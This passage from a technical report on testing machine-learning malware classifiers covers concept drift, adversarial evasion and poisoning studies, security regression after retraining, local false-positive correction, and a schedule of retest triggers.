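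They applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps, training on those from 2014 and testing on each month of 2015 and 2016. The Drebin detector's F-measure was 0.91 when they mixed apps of all dates and 0.58 under the three rules. For another detector, MaMaDroid, it fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A neural network that used Drebin's features scored highest under the rules, at 0.64.

To summarise such a decline in one number, they proposed the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the classifier's score in month k and N is the number of months, then

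AUT = 1 / (N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

AUT averages a classifier's score over time, so a classifier that never makes a mistake has an AUT of 1. The stability score in EXE-Bench is a similar average. Such averages can hide a large drop, since a classifier whose score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 has the same AUT as one whose score stays at 0.6. A company deciding when to retest needs the monthly scores.

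In Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, retraining on a small share of new apps gave most of the benefit of retraining on all of them. Drebin's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71 when the researchers labelled the 1% of new apps that it classified with the least confidence, roughly 30 a month, and retrained it on them. Labelling 10% raised the AUT to 0.80, and labelling all of the roughly 3,000 new apps each month raised it to 0.82.

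The extended version of *TESSERACT*, by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), covers 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and adds case studies of Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. A passing test result may therefore stay valid longer for a Windows classifier than for an Android one, at least for ordinary malware.

### Android detectors under attack as they age

Those experiments left out attacks on the classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) tests whether classifiers' robustness to attack also declines over time. It uses KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, including about 78,000 run on real phones and 64,000 run on emulators. Static features record which permissions an app requests and which system messages it responds to. Behavioural features count the system calls it makes when it runs.

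The researchers trained and tested seven types of classifier in three main ways. In the same-year test, the training and test apps came from the same year. In the cross-year test, they trained a classifier on one year's apps and used it on later years without updating it. In the expanding-window test, they retrained it each year on all the data so far. They later added a version that used only the last three years of data.

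To attack each classifier, they trained a simple stand-in model on the same training data, calculated which features to change to fool the stand-in, and used the altered data on the classifier itself. After they removed impossible values, the attack changed between four and five features per app on average. The table gives the results for apps on real phones, and its last column shows how far accuracy on altered data fell below accuracy in the same-year test.

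| Features | Training data | Accuracy on unaltered data | Accuracy on altered data | Loss against the same-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | One year, no updates | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 points |
| Static | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 points |
| Static | Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 6.8 points |
| Behavioural | One year, no updates | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 points |
| Behavioural | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 points |
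| Behavioural | Last three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 17.5 points |

The loss tended to grow with the number of years between training and testing. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when they always rise together, ranged from 0.56 to 0.76 across the four combinations of device and feature type.

The behavioural results provide little evidence about attacks, because this attack barely affected those classifiers and nearly all of their loss in accuracy came from ordinary drift. The static results are better evidence that robustness itself declines over time. In several of the static cross-year tests, accuracy fell faster on altered data than on unaltered data, especially for classifiers trained on the earliest years.

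Retraining on all the data so far removed most of the loss for static features but made the behavioural classifiers less accurate. The paper also concludes that this retraining made attacks less successful, but in its summary figures the attack overturned a larger share of correct verdicts after retraining in all four combinations. For static features on real phones, for example, the share rose from 18.2% to 23.6%.

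The researchers altered only the lists of numbers that represent apps and built no working apps, so the sizes of these losses do not carry over to real malware. The study is still a good reason to give robustness results a separate expiry date, because accuracy on altered apps can fall while accuracy on ordinary apps holds steady.

### Continuous retraining of network detectors

Retraining looks much more effective in a study of network-level detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, retrained three detectors every day on a mixture of new and older traffic that contained no adversarial samples. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector on one day, and used that knowledge to attack it on the same day and after one and two rounds of retraining. The table shows accuracy under the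 strongest type of attack for the neural network designs, on a test set that was half malicious.

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear classifier | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Their explanation is that these attacks push traffic just over the boundary a detector draws between malicious and benign. Retraining moves the boundary, so a change calculated for the old detector no longer pushes traffic in the right direction.

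The attacker in this experiment never updated its knowledge, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes. They also altered lists of numbers instead of real traffic, covered only three days, and used a dataset with known labelling errors.

The two studies are consistent once we account for what each attacker knew. The network attacker worked from an old copy of the detector, while the Android attacker had a new stand-in model for every version of the classifier. Retraining seems to make old attacks less effective without making the new model much harder to attack. A retest that only replays last year's adversarial samples would therefore make a retrained classifier look more robust than it is, so testers have to generate new samples by attacking the new version.

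### The risks of retraining

Attackers can poison a classifier by corrupting its training data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments. In one, poisoning 5% of the data made a tool that sorts malware into groups merge all 40 groups into one. In another, poisoning made a classifier accept one chosen type of malware without changing its accuracy on the rest. Testers would miss the second attack if they checked only the overall detection rate, so they should keep a sealed set of labelled malware from many families, never use it for training, and check the detection rate for each family after every update.

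Some companies use a drift detector to decide which new files need labelling or when to retrain, and attackers can target the detector too. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. Testers should therefore attack the classifier and the drift detector together.

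Retraining can also make a model miss malware that its previous version detected. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression. They updated Android classifiers with three months of new apps at a time and found that an update could stop detecting up to 3–6% of the malware that the previous version had caught. This can happen even when average performance improves. If an update starts detecting eight malware samples in every 100 and stops detecting five others, the detection rate rises by three points, but an attacker can go back to using those five.

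Robustness can regress in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that an updated image classifier could fail on adversarial examples that the old one had classified correctly, even if the update improved robustness on average. The experiments did not include malware classifiers, but the cause is general, since training usually minimises the average error and does not protect individual verdicts.

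The retrained classifier is also a new product that has not passed the old test. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, offer a test design for classifiers that change often. They trained Android detectors on apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured them over 30 months. They did this under three conditions:

- no attacker;
- an attack on every monthly version, with the altered malware kept out of the training data;
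- an attacker who alters every malicious app, so that altered versions replace the originals in the training data.

The second condition measures the robustness of each release, and the third shows what happens when the attacks feed into retraining.

Herzog and colleagues also built a detector, MalSets, that keeps its robustness by design. Attackers often hide malware by adding harmless content that outweighs the suspicious parts. MalSets keeps only the strongest evidence for each of its internal measurements and gives none of them a negative weight, so adding content can never lower the malware score. None of the five attacks they tried got past it. These constraints are part of the model's structure, so retraining can't remove them, but they don't protect against attackers who delete or disguise the suspicious parts.

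### Correcting false alarms locally

A company may not need to retrain a whole model to deal with a few files it wrongly flags. In *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, Raff, Filar and Holt (2020) proposed a way to correct a classifier on the customer's own network. They worked on Microsoft Office documents containing macros, which are small programs inside a document. Allowlists don't work well for these documents because a document's digital fingerprint changes every time someone saves it.

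The vendor's deployed classifier detected 99.65% of malicious documents at a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. But it flagged all 58 harmless files in a set that came mostly from two widely used financial tools, and no usable threshold would have prevented this.

Raff and colleagues used the neural network MalConv to turn each file into a list of numbers x, which a final layer multiplies by weights w to get a score. The score is positive for malware and negative for benign files. When an analyst reports a false alarm, the software makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the file a score of exactly −1:

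new w = w − x × (1 + w·x) / ‖x‖²

Here w·x is the file's old score and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The classifier received the 58 files one at a time, in each of 200 random orders. On average, it needed only two or three corrections before it got all the remaining files right.

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the adjustable classifier detected only 58% of malicious documents, compared with 99.65% for the original. After the corrections, it detected 28% at the old threshold, because each correction had pushed it towards calling files benign. Resetting the threshold brought detection back to 58%. Raff and colleagues therefore recommended using the original classifier until a customer meets a false alarm that it cannot resolve, then switching to the adjustable one until a new version of the original handles all of that customer's past false alarms.

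A wrong correction could do serious damage, for example if an analyst marks real malware as harmless. The software therefore compares the classifier before and after each correction on 1,024 summary points that stand for the training data, and warns the user or refuses the change if performance drops too far. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled files, the estimated damage closely matched the real damage. They did not study adversarial attacks, though. A correction that hardly changes average performance could still let one kind of adversarial sample through, so the company should rerun its seeded samples after each correction.

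Later research applies the same principle of minimal change to whole updates. Ghiani and colleagues add a penalty during training when the new model's output moves away from the old model's, with extra weight on files the old model got right. On one collection of 75,000 apps, the penalty cut the malware lost per update from 3.40% to 1.19% for one training method. On a larger collection, it lowered the overall detection rate from 85.0% to 81.2%. The penalty makes a model more consistent partly by slowing its learning about new malware. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* uses a similar constraint to preserve robustness.

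### When to test again

When the company approves the classifier, it should also decide on the retests and name the person who can switch it back to advisory mode or restore the previous version. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Any new model or decision threshold | Run the seeded samples, compare the new and current versions in shadow mode for a day, and attack the new version on 100 files |
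| Change in the alarm rate | Weekly average 30% above or below its level in the trial | Check for lost telemetry and newly installed software, then measure the false alarm rate again |
| Missed seeded sample | Any sample that the product stopped when the company approved it | Repeat on a second machine, and rerun the test-network attack if the product misses it again |
| New attack technique | A credible report of a method that the tests did not include | Add the method to the attack and run it with and without the defence |
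| Time | Six months since the last full test | Repeat every test against every pass mark |

The alarm rate can't replace the seeded samples. If the classifier stopped detecting malware altogether, it would lose only the five correct alarms out of 23, and this 22% drop would not set off the trigger.

A weekly run of 50 seeded samples on isolated laptops would be much more sensitive. If an update made the product miss 5% of the malware it used to stop, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 would get through. If it missed 3%, the chance would be 78%. The log should record which layer stopped each sample, because the vendor may add the files to its blocklist, after which they would no longer test the classifier.

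The company can adjust the six-month interval to its own results. Suppose the product must stop at least 70% of altered files. It stops 76% in the first test, and three months later it stops 72% of files altered by a new attack. At that rate it would fall to 70% in another month and a half, so the next full test should come before then.

The company could also bring a test forward when a drift detector finds that the data has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares retraining at fixed intervals with retraining only when a detector finds such a change, which is meant to reduce the number of retrained models. The company should keep the fixed test date as well, because a detector may miss an adversarial sample that resembles benign software.
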